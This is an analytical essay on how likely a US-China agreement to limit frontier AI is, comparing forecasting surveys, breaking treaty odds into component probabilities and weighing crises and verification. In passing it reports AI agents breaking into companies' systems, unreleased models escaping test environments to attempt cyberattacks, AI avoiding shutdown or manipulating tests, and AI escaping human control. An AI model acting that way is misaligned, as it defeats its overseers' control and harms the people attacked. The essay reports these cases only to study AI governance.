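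A government may also hesitate to sign if it can't see how the agreement would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a compute limit that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has expanded a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. An easier exit makes states more likely to sign but also makes the limit less secure, so a forecaster who expects states to sign something could reasonably doubt that it would last ten years.

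Finke calls current efforts to reach an agreement "very early", and notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. Finke recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and how to address them, and expects many contradictory answers. Such a survey could help people estimate the odds of a treaty by showing whether experts in the two countries fear the same things, though it would not produce those odds itself.

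Think tanks have mostly reached similar conclusions, in words rather than numbers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British institute Chatham House, argues that countries chasing growth won't accept regulation that slows it and that rivals can't trust each other to limit military capabilities. The paper says rapid progress may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction become too severe. A crisis could then quickly bring binding international change, it adds, if the people involved had prepared for it.

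Henry and Shattuck also conclude from the Perry World House conference that differences between the American, European and Chinese systems make broad, universal treaties "nearly impossible". They see more hope for narrow commitments that states can verify, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command or not attacking AI infrastructure in peacetime. A ban on AI in nuclear command would be an international limit on AI use, so they don't consider every such limit nearly impossible.

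Some researchers compare an agreement with other strategies. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* considers cooperative development, an attempt by one side to gain a strategic advantage, and a global moratorium. It calls the moratorium the "least intrinsically viable" of the three, but says it might still be necessary if advanced AI proves very hard to control or arrives very soon. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues rate the feasibility of nine approaches as red, yellow or green. Such rankings and ratings can help funders choose between projects, but they are not probabilities.

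### Who chooses this work

People who think an AI treaty is impossible have little reason to spend years drafting one, so people who write treaty proposals probably rate the chances higher than equally well-informed people who work on something else. The 2023 forecast may also be biased because it assumed a hard push by the researcher's own colleagues, and people can easily overestimate what their profession can achieve.

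A researcher who gives a treaty a 3% chance may still think that working on one is the best use of a career if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues seem to reason this way, since they consider a halt the only acceptable response to the danger while admitting that governments don't want one. Their decision to write a treaty is therefore better evidence of how serious they think the danger is than of how likely they think a treaty is.

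Close knowledge of the obstacles probably lowers researchers' estimates. Someone who has tried to write inspection rules knows many ways the talks could collapse, while an outsider may picture leaders signing a short statement of principles. Specialists can be too pessimistic, though, because negotiators often leave the hard parts for later. As Finke points out, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its members to research but set no binding limits on emissions. The limits came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. A specialist who had listed every unsolved problem in 1985 might have given that protocol poor odds.

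The European panel provides a little evidence on how these effects balance. Eighteen of the 21 people who answered wanted robust global governance, and six of 22 thought it likely. If wanting something makes people expect it, the effect was too weak to bring the share who expected it close to a majority. But Ojanen and colleagues published only totals, so the results don't show whether the six were the keenest supporters or the people who knew most about treaties.

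A larger survey could ask each researcher how much they want a particular limit, how likely they think it is by a fixed date, and how long they have worked on the subject. If knowing the obstacles makes researchers more pessimistic, veterans should give lower odds than newcomers who want the limit just as much. That comparison would miss researchers who lost hope and left the field, so the survey would need to include some of them too.

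## How far the groups differ once the questions are made comparable

The published percentages on whether states will limit AI run from 9% to 70%, mostly because the groups were asked different questions. Experts and superforecasters on LEAP are the only two groups with published answers to the same question about restricting AI, and their medians match. The results below cannot show which of the three groups (policy practitioners, governance researchers and forecasters) considers an international limit most likely.

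### The results side by side

The annual rates in this table assume a constant chance from the month of the forecast to the deadline. The rate for the release restriction is a range because "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year. The last row shows a preference, included because readers could mistake it for a forecast. It comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government.

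| What the row concerns | Who answered | Asked | Event | Deadline | Answer | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding international rule | Foreign-policy experts, CFR | Apr–Jun 2026 | Treaty on frontier AI in force, with verification | By 2035 | Not in the published text | – |
| Binding treaty that may only monitor | Users, Metaculus | Late 2024 | US and China are party to an AI treaty | 2030 | 20% | 4.4% |
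| Binding treaty that may only monitor | Users, Metaculus | July 2025 | US and China are party to an AI treaty | 2030 | 19% | 4.6% |
| Treaty signed, perhaps not yet binding | Users, Metaculus | Dec 2024 | US and China sign an AI treaty | Before 2030 | 35% | 8.3% |
| Treaty signed, perhaps not yet binding | Users, Metaculus | Dec 2024 | US and China sign an AI treaty | Before 2040 | 70% | 7.7% |
| International limit, binding or not | Users, Metaculus | June 2026 | US-China agreement to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% | 3.6% |
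| International limit, binding or not | Traders, Manifold | Mar 2026 | Enforced moratorium on frontier AGI | End of 2033 | 23% | 3.3% |
| International limit, conditional | One governance researcher | Spring 2023 | Serious US-China talks, if leaders and public are alarmed | None | 40% | – |
| International body without a limit | Users, Metaculus | July 2026 | New AI safety organisation with three G7 members | Before 2029 | 35% | 16% |
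| National action | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–Jun 2026 | US, UK or EU restricts an AI release | By 2030 | 50% | 14–18% |
| National action | Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | May–Jun 2026 | US, UK or EU restricts an AI release | By 2030 | 50% | 14–18% |
| National action | Users, Metaculus | June 2026 | US restricts compute capacity | Before 2050 | 39.9% | 2.1% |
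| General coherence | Foreign-policy experts, Brandt and Segal | Apr–Jun 2026 | How unified AI rules will be | By 2035 | Median score of 29 out of 100 | – |
| General governance | 22 European AI experts | Apr 2024 | Robust global AI governance | End of the decade | 6 of 22 say likely | – |
| General cooperation | Geostrategists, Aylward and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2025 | Field where cooperation will grow most | Ten years | 20% choose technology governance | – |
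| Preference | Security practitioners, Institute for Security and Technology | Apr–Jul 2026 | US should pursue arms control for AI weapons | None | 61% in favour | – |

No row gives a probability for an agreement that must be both legally binding and restrictive. CFR's question sets the strictest requirement for legal force, but it has no published answer.

### Which comparisons hold up

The table's figures do not rank the groups by optimism, because they measure different things. The 50% from LEAP's experts concerns one government acting alone, and the 29 from foreign-policy experts is a rating. Metaculus users have the lowest figure, 9%, but they also gave a 70% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty before 2040. Ranked by that forecast, they would be the most hopeful group in the table.

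Even the full answers to CFR's treaty question might not show whether its respondents disagree with the Metaculus forecasters. If the annual rate behind the 9% forecast held until 2035, the chance of a US-China agreement by then would be about 27%. A CFR respondent who gave a treaty that chance could reasonably choose "unlikely", so nearly everyone in CFR's sample could have chosen it without being more pessimistic than the Metaculus forecasters.

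The match between LEAP's experts and superforecasters is much better evidence of agreement, because both groups answered identically worded questions in the same weeks. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports the medians as years, so one group could still expect a restriction some months before the other.

In the same wave, both groups also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%, while the general public gave it 35%. Superforecasters had usually expected less from AI than experts where the two groups differed in the panel's early waves, but here they gave the higher estimate, so they are not necessarily the more sceptical group about treaties.

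Practitioners have given no estimate that can be compared with the forecasters' estimates. When the Institute for Security and Technology asked whether the United States should pursue arms control for AI weapons, 10% said no and 17% were uncertain. Most of the 14 people who chose "other" gave conditional support, and some of them doubted that states could design or enforce such an agreement. Respondents also rated how well various measures would reduce catastrophic risk. International coordination came last, with 44% expressing confidence in it. Respondents may doubt that governments will agree or that an agreement would work, but the two can't be told apart from the rating.

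These practitioners gave probabilities on other subjects, so they could presumably have given one for a treaty. Two of the survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. One of them, Bridget Williams, said at the launch that her institute had previously found people in national security very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). That difficulty may partly explain why officials and superforecasters so rarely answer the same questions.

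Even where both groups gave probabilities, they were judging different events. The practitioners estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. LEAP defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. A practitioner and a panelist who both answered 3% would therefore hold very different views of the danger.

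Governance researchers are just as hard to place, since the table has no unconditional probability from them as a group.

### Why the answers look further apart than they are

The event being forecast makes the clearest difference of the four things that vary between rows. Metaculus users gave a 9% chance to a US-China limit and a 35% chance to a new AI safety organisation by the same deadline, in forecasts made only a month apart. Different users answering each question may explain some of the gap, but most of it is probably because an organisation is easier to set up than a limit.

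Forecasts of AI itself are just as sensitive to definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. It adds that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Framing could also affect forecasts of limits on AI. LEAP asked when a government would restrict a release, whereas Metaculus asks for the chance of an agreement before a fixed date, and the same person might give different answers in the two formats.

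Differences in deadlines are easier to adjust for. The chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty doubles between the 2030 and 2040 rows, but the annual rate barely changes.

The survey dates are a bigger problem, because every survey in the table had closed by 14 September 2026, before that month's summit. By then, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Mauro reports a similar warning from Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the practitioner survey's lead author, who pointed out that her survey closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems earlier in the summer.

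The table can show only how forecasts moved in quieter times. Between late 2024 and July 2025, the forecast chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2030 fell from 20% to 19%, about the drop we would expect just because less time remained.

Even a large change of mind after the summit might be hard to spot. Suppose the summit had persuaded Metaculus users to double the annual rate implied by their 9% forecast in June, from 3.6% to 7.2%. In early December, with about 25 months left before the deadline, they would give the agreement a 14% chance, compared with about 7% if they had not changed their minds. The forecast would have risen only five points since June.

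LEAP's two release-restriction rows are the only pair in the table that differ only in who answered, and the answer is 50% in both. The choice of respondents can still matter a great deal. On the harm question, the public's answer was 27 points below the experts'. But people don't usually include the public when they compare groups' views on treaties.

### Whose views are missing

Americans dominate most of the samples where respondents' nationality is known. They make up about half of the Atlantic Council's respondents, and CFR's sample leans even more towards North America, with only about a dozen people in Europe. Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each supplied no more than two people, under 1% of those who gave a location.

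The Atlantic Council's survey had a wider geographic reach. About 80 of its respondents (18%) were citizens of countries in the Global South, more than half of them from Latin America and the Caribbean. Four respondents were from India, two from Nigeria and one from Indonesia, three countries with a combined population of about two billion.

Aylward and colleagues found that 76% of respondents from the Global South expected China to be the top economic power by 2036, compared with 54% of other respondents. Those from the Global South were also more likely to expect a world war in the next decade (48% compared with 40%). Across all respondents, 58% expected China to be the top economic power. If four-fifths of the respondents had come from the Global South, roughly its share of the world's population, and each group had answered in the same way, that figure would have been about 72%.

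Aylward and colleagues don't report a regional split for technology governance, so it is unclear whether a more representative sample would expect more cooperation on AI. People in countries without frontier developers might welcome limits on other countries' models, but they might also suspect that a treaty would lock them out of the technology.

The shortage of Chinese respondents matters most, since China would have to accept any agreement of the kind Metaculus asks about. Neither the Atlantic Council nor CFR reached many people there, and none of the published results in the table lists Chinese experts' answers separately. American respondents can judge how the Senate might vote on a treaty, but they are mostly guessing about what inspections Beijing would allow, and could be wrong in either direction.

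European evidence comes mainly from the panel of 22, six of whom (27%) thought robust global governance was likely. Fewer than 20% of CFR's respondents gave coherence a score of 50 or more. These figures do not establish that Europeans are more hopeful. Even if the 22 had been a random sample of European experts, the true share among such experts could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 50%. The two questions also described different things and were asked two years apart.

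*Phase 2 AGI Governance Research* (2024), an international survey by the Millennium Project, asked how effective a treaty would be if it put the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, with equal access rights for all members. That would be a much stricter limit than most forecasting platforms ask about. The answers do not show how likely respondents thought such a treaty was, because someone could rate it highly effective but see no political chance of its adoption.

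Adjusting for age makes only a small difference on the one CFR question with a published age breakdown. Younger respondents were more likely to expect AI capabilities to stay concentrated, with those aged 50 to 64 in between at 53%. Giving the three age groups equal weight would raise the overall figure from 46% to about 49%, because the sample skewed old, but not overwhelmingly. However, there were almost no respondents under 35, and reweighting cannot make up for their missing opinions. Brandt and Segal give no age breakdown for the coherence score.

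Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and the 9% forecast may come from fewer than 144 people, because Metaculus shows it in a list with a count of 144 above it and 49 below. If 49 is correct, the forecast rests on about twice as many people as the older treaty questions, and it deserves less of an advantage over them than it would with 144.

Practitioners also chose whether to take part, and their questionnaire had more than 70 questions. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey and was a partner in it. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Still, officials who dismiss talk of AI catastrophe may have been less inclined to complete the survey, which would tend to raise the share of respondents in favour of arms control.

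### Disagreement inside each group

On the release restriction, the median expert and the median superforecaster did not differ. The median expert's 25% and 75% dates were 2028 and 2034. That six-year range reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, and experts also disagree with one another.

Murphy and colleagues found in earlier waves that experts disagreed with each other as much as each expert was individually uncertain. If the same is true here, the middle half of the experts' best guesses would also span about six years. This is a rough inference from other questions, but it suggests that two experts chosen at random would usually differ by more than the two groups do.

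Security practitioners disagreed among themselves even more visibly. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology found that answers clustered at both ends, so relatively few people gave an estimate near the median. Tkeshelashvili nevertheless said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control in that time, which fits only the upper cluster.

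The practitioners also disagreed about how effective international coordination is. Their ratings varied more than for any other measure on the list, with a meaningful share of respondents at every point from "not effective" to "highly effective". On average they had little faith in coordination, but a good many rated it more highly.

CFR's respondents agreed with each other more on governance than the European panel did. Most of their coherence scores were on the low side, while the panel split almost evenly between unlikely, neutral and likely. Metaculus's list shows only the combined forecast of 9%, which could be the median even if half of the users were near 2% and a quarter were above 30%.

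LEAP is therefore the only source in the table with enough published detail to compare the spread within a group to the gap between groups, and the spread within groups is much larger. This fits what Sarma and colleagues found in forecasts of AI progress, where people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reached very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If treaty forecasts are similar, a person's profession will be a poor guide to the odds they give.

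## Which assumptions drive the disagreement

Two people with the same job and information can give a treaty very different odds, and a published median doesn't show why. Breaking each forecast into parts helps explain the difference. For the United States and China to agree on a limit by a deadline, leaders in both countries usually have to see a need for one, both governments have to be willing to accept one, and they have to conclude a deal with the required terms in the time that remains.

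The chance of a limit by the deadline is the product of the three probabilities, as long as each one assumes that the previous step has happened:

P(limit) = P(need) × P(willing, given need) × P(deal, given willingness)

### Moderate differences multiply

The two forecasters in this table are invented, and their numbers are illustrations, not estimates from any survey.

| | Leaders see a need | Both are willing, given the need | They conclude a deal, given willingness | Limit by the deadline |
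|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful forecaster | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Hopeful forecaster | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

The two forecasters are only 20 points apart on each of two questions, willingness and the deal itself, yet the hopeful forecaster's overall figure is more than seven times as high. If the doubtful forecaster adopted only her estimate of the need, his forecast would rise to 7.2%. If he adopted only her other two estimates, it would rise to 7.5%. Either change would close about a quarter of the gap between their overall forecasts.

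People can also reach the same forecast from different assumptions. Multiplying 90%, 20% and 50% gives 9%, the figure Metaculus users gave in June for a US-China limit before 2029, and so does multiplying 30%, 60% and 50%. Someone with the first set of numbers is nearly sure that leaders will be alarmed but doubts that rivals will cooperate. Someone with the second doubts that leaders will be alarmed but thinks rivals would probably cooperate if they were. If an accident then convinced every leader that AI needed limits, the first forecast would rise from 9% to 10% and the second from 9% to 30%.

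The formula leaves out cases where governments see little danger but might still agree to a limit, for example to win a trade concession or to keep other countries out of the market. A full estimate would add the probability of those cases.

### How fast AI improves

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they wrote in November that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

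LEAP's panelists gave much later dates for a broader milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected most panelists to agree by 2050 that such a system existed, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both dates assume the panel will agree before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, someone with the median expert's views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, and wouldn't put it at 50% until the late 2050s.

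These forecasts concern different milestones, since a lab could automate its own research years before machines outperform nearly every lawyer and accountant. But AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is a demanding standard too, so definitions probably explain only part of the gap. The survey dates also explain some of it. LEAP's panelists answered about six months before METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues used that estimate to calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, there had been less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

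The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Three months later, the group's forecast jumped to 2027. A treaty forecast that relies on one of these dates should be revised about as often as the dates change.

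Fast progress can raise the odds of a limit because it makes the danger harder to ignore. Leaders who watch AI systems take over the work of their best scientists will probably ask what comes next. Lifland and colleagues use this reasoning to recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their predicted date for the superhuman researcher assumes no such slowdown.

Fast progress also leaves less time to negotiate. In a 2023 forecast, the governance researcher estimated that leaders would likely take four years to sign an agreement after becoming alarmed, with a 5% chance of taking less than two. If leaders became alarmed at the start of 2027 and the superhuman researcher arrived that December, their chance of signing before then would be about 1 in 2,000 under the same forecast. Negotiators can move faster when the groundwork exists. American, British and Soviet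 negotiators finished the partial nuclear test ban in under two weeks in July 1963, after their governments had discussed a ban for years.

A government that acts late may also no longer be able to enforce a limit. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes several ways this could happen. Powerful chips could spread too widely to track, better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a developer needs, or someone could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett warns that the point of no return may be impossible to recognise when it comes, and recommends acting early so that restraint remains possible.

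With invented numbers again, and a deadline of 2035, the two effects could combine like this:

| AI progress | Need | Willing | Deal | Limit by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 40% | 60% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| Very fast | 90% | 40% | 10% | 3.6% |

Here the odds of a treaty are highest when AI progress is neither slow nor very fast. A survey might therefore find almost no correlation between respondents' AI timelines and their treaty forecasts, even if every respondent had thought hard about timelines. Those who expected slow progress and those who expected very fast progress would give similar odds for opposite reasons.

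Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give the faster scenarios more weight than a survey median suggests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. The squared errors of those forecasts were 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. LEAP's forecasts of programming ability also turned out too low, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

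The spring survey provides a more recent example. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had made most of the year's expected progress with more than seven months left.

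Past underestimates of AI progress don't show that treaty forecasts are too low as well. If AI advances faster than forecast, leaders would be more likely to see a need for a deal but less likely to have time to reach one. Errors about technology are also weak evidence of whether a forecaster understands diplomacy.

No published survey results compare people's AI timelines with their own treaty forecasts, so the evidence linking the two comes from forecasters' written reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in LEAP's wave on major risks, forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it gave policymakers and society less time to adapt. They were explaining forecasts of catastrophe, so applying their reasoning to treaties is an inference.

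### How dangerous AI seems, and to whom

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to run at three times its recent pace for two years before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Evidence that AI had done this would therefore have removed most of the groups' disagreement about speed, though people who agree about speed can still disagree about harm.

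The specialists and superforecasters also disagreed about consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close the gap. The survey had only 18 participants, so these medians could easily change in a larger one, and METR treats them as suggestive only.

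In an older study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out where such gaps come from. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about it. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The institute asked them to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

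The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the median worried participant moved from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Short-term predictions also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

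The two groups mostly disagreed about the longer term. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

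A sceptic could expect states to limit AI eventually and still give very low odds of a treaty by 2035, because the sceptic thinks leaders have centuries to see the need. Forecasts for a deadline ten years away therefore depend more on when someone expects the danger to become obvious than on whether they think AI will ever be dangerous.

The groups also had different expectations of how well society would respond to dangerous AI. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their risk estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to growing attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. One moved from 21% to 18%, partly because they now thought it somewhat likely that the EU and the US would adopt rules that reduced the risk. Expecting limits can therefore lower someone's estimate of the danger, even though a high estimate can also be a reason to expect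 limits. If both kinds of people answered the same survey, their views of the danger might not predict their treaty forecasts at all.

Anyone forecasting a treaty also has to judge what leaders will believe, which may differ from the forecaster's own view. A worried specialist might think leaders will ignore the problem until it is too late. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% might expect a frightening demonstration to cause a panic and a hasty treaty. Sceptics in the study typically found theoretical arguments weak but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. If leaders respond the same way, an incident will persuade them more than an open letter will.

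The 2024 study did not include a question on the odds of a treaty, so it does not directly link perceived danger to treaty forecasts. In a companion project that came slightly closer, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked a handful of superforecasters which future events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most informative event was that, by 2050, AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and a panel of experts then finds that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance, and on average it would have multiplied their estimates of extinction risk by 23.

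Only seven people answered that question, and one person's strong opinion heavily influenced the result. Still, it suggests that superforecasters care about how governments respond to a disaster as well as about the disaster itself. By contrast, a Metaculus question about compute restrictions ranked 17th of the 23 questions by how much the answer would tell them. Learning the answer would barely have changed their estimates of extinction risk, but the ranking doesn't show how likely they thought restrictions were. They may have doubted that restrictions would have much effect, or thought the danger too small for restrictions to matter.

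### Warning events

Most forecasters expect AI to cause serious harm. LEAP's median probabilities of a major harm event by the end of 2050 were 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Both groups also told the Forecasting Research Institute that, if such an event did happen, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and 18% and 35% for superforecasters.

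Even a sceptic who accepted these forecasts might not change his treaty forecast much. Suppose the doubtful forecaster from the first table, forecasting limits by 2035, thinks leaders would see a need for them 80% of the time after such an event and 30% of the time without one. If he accepts a 31% chance of the event, his probability that leaders will see a need rises from 30% to about 46%. His forecast of a limit rises from 2.7% to 4.1%, because he still doubts that governments would be willing or able to agree.

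Whether a major harm event leads to international limits could depend more on the kind of event than on its size. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. A government might treat a failed power grid as an engineering fault and tighten its own safety standards. Fifty deaths would be enough to count as a major harm event, but many airliner crashes kill more people, and a crash usually leads to an investigation rather than a treaty. A cyberattack could reduce willingness to agree to limits if Washington blamed Beijing for it. An AI system escaping its developer's control would be a stronger reason for joint limits, since either country could be the next victim.

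The experts considered much worse disasters much less likely. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 5% if it is rapid. No one has collected similar survey data on how the likelihood of treaties depends on the speed of AI progress.

Most experts in Brandt and Segal's survey thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and some LEAP panelists expected warning events to trigger protective rules. Neither survey shows how much an accident would raise the chance of a US-China limit.

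### Whether rules have to wait for a crisis

Chatham House argues that durable rules may come only after a crisis, based on what each government would have to give up. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them without binding itself to a treaty. China does not want outsiders inspecting its confidential models. Poorer countries want access to the technology, and the EU worries about falling further behind. Each therefore has a reason to delay strict rules, even if all of them would be safer under such rules.

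Governments are also badly equipped to act before something goes wrong. Chatham House contrasts an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Regulators depend on the companies for information about what the models can do. International bodies that work by consensus tend to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept. Governments that disagree about the facts also have trouble agreeing that a risk is serious enough to act on.

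Chatham House expects attention to AI to grow over the next two years while the deadlock between the great powers continues. In terms of the three probabilities, on this view leaders may well see a need for limits, but they won't be willing to act until a crisis changes their incentives. This year's diplomacy fits that account so far. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes several incidents in which unreleased AI models broke out of companies' secure test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Those incidents helped prompt the heads of leading labs to call for a slowdown, but the September summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, with no limit.

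The best objection is that a crisis could come too late for limits to be practical. Barnett's list of dangers includes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Once thousands of people have copied such a model, a treaty can't recall it, so the chance of an effective deal would be close to zero even if governments were willing. Rules may still come only after a crisis, but this objection makes that prospect more worrying, because the crisis that made governments willing could also make the rules unenforceable.

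Another objection is that states have sometimes agreed on limits before any disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases on a continent where nobody had fought. But the great powers gave up little under either treaty. A cap on frontier AI would take something valuable from the companies and armed forces that already use it, so these treaties are weaker precedents for such a cap than they seem.

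The claim that limits will come only after a crisis is also hard to test, because historians can nearly always find an alarming event shortly before an agreement between two governments and call it the crisis. A forecaster who accepts the claim has to decide how bad the event must be, since a limit can't be more likely than the crisis it requires. If any harm event under LEAP's definition is enough, a median expert who accepts the claim can give a limit by 2035 at most about a 31% chance. If the event must kill a tenth of humanity, that expert can give a limit by 2030 at most a 1% chance, even with rapid AI progress.

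To measure the link between crises and treaties, a forecaster would need to estimate the chance of an international limit on AI both with a crisis and without one. None of the published surveys has reported both estimates, so the link rests on argument and historical analogy.

### Whether distrust rules out a deal

Even if both governments come to see a need for limits, restraint makes sense for each only if it is confident enough that the other is also holding back. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Washington may lose a strategic advantage if American labs slow down while China continues at full speed. If China restrains its developers but suspects that American labs are carrying on in secret, it has every reason to break the agreement.

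Chatham House thinks this problem can't be solved for now. Both governments hope that artificial general intelligence will give whoever builds it first an advantage that the other can't match, and China can't accept checks that let third parties see confidential models and training methods. An agreement without such checks would require the two sides to trust each other, which they don't.

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering, replies that the agreement doesn't have to depend on trust. Perfect verification is impossible, but monitoring could make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that both countries would be better off complying.

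Detection is "likely enough" when cheating would leave a country worse off on average. Suppose the country gains *G* if it cheats undetected, loses *L* if the other side catches it, and is caught with probability *d*. Cheating leaves it worse off on average when *d* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need to catch cheating more than half the time. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch it more than 90% of the time.

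People who disagree about verification may therefore be disagreeing about how much a country could gain by cheating. Someone who expects AI to improve trade and weapons gradually will see a modest gain and find imperfect inspections good enough, but someone who expects the winner of the race to dominate the world will find almost no inspection regime good enough, because no penalty would be as bad as losing. The second person may also be more alarmed about AI, in which case the same belief makes limits seem both more necessary and less likely.

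Wagman would have the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, rather than wait for a disaster or try to negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. Specified kinds of development would slow or stop when those signs showed that safeguards could not keep up with the approaching danger. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, growing biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual increases in chip use.

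Some of these signs would be easier for a rival to check than others. Inspectors can learn a good deal about chip use by counting processors and measuring electricity, without seeing the confidential information that China wants to protect. They would need access to the lab to find out how much research AI does by itself or whether it manipulates tests. So the Chinese objection that Chatham House describes would rule out much of what Wagman wants to monitor, though it would still allow some kinds of verification. American companies would probably object too, to protect their own trade secrets.

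Goldstein and Salib argue that a deal to slow AI requires bargaining power, because China won't accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, so that a mutual slowdown becomes the better choice for Beijing. The obvious way for Washington to do that is to tighten the chip controls it already has.

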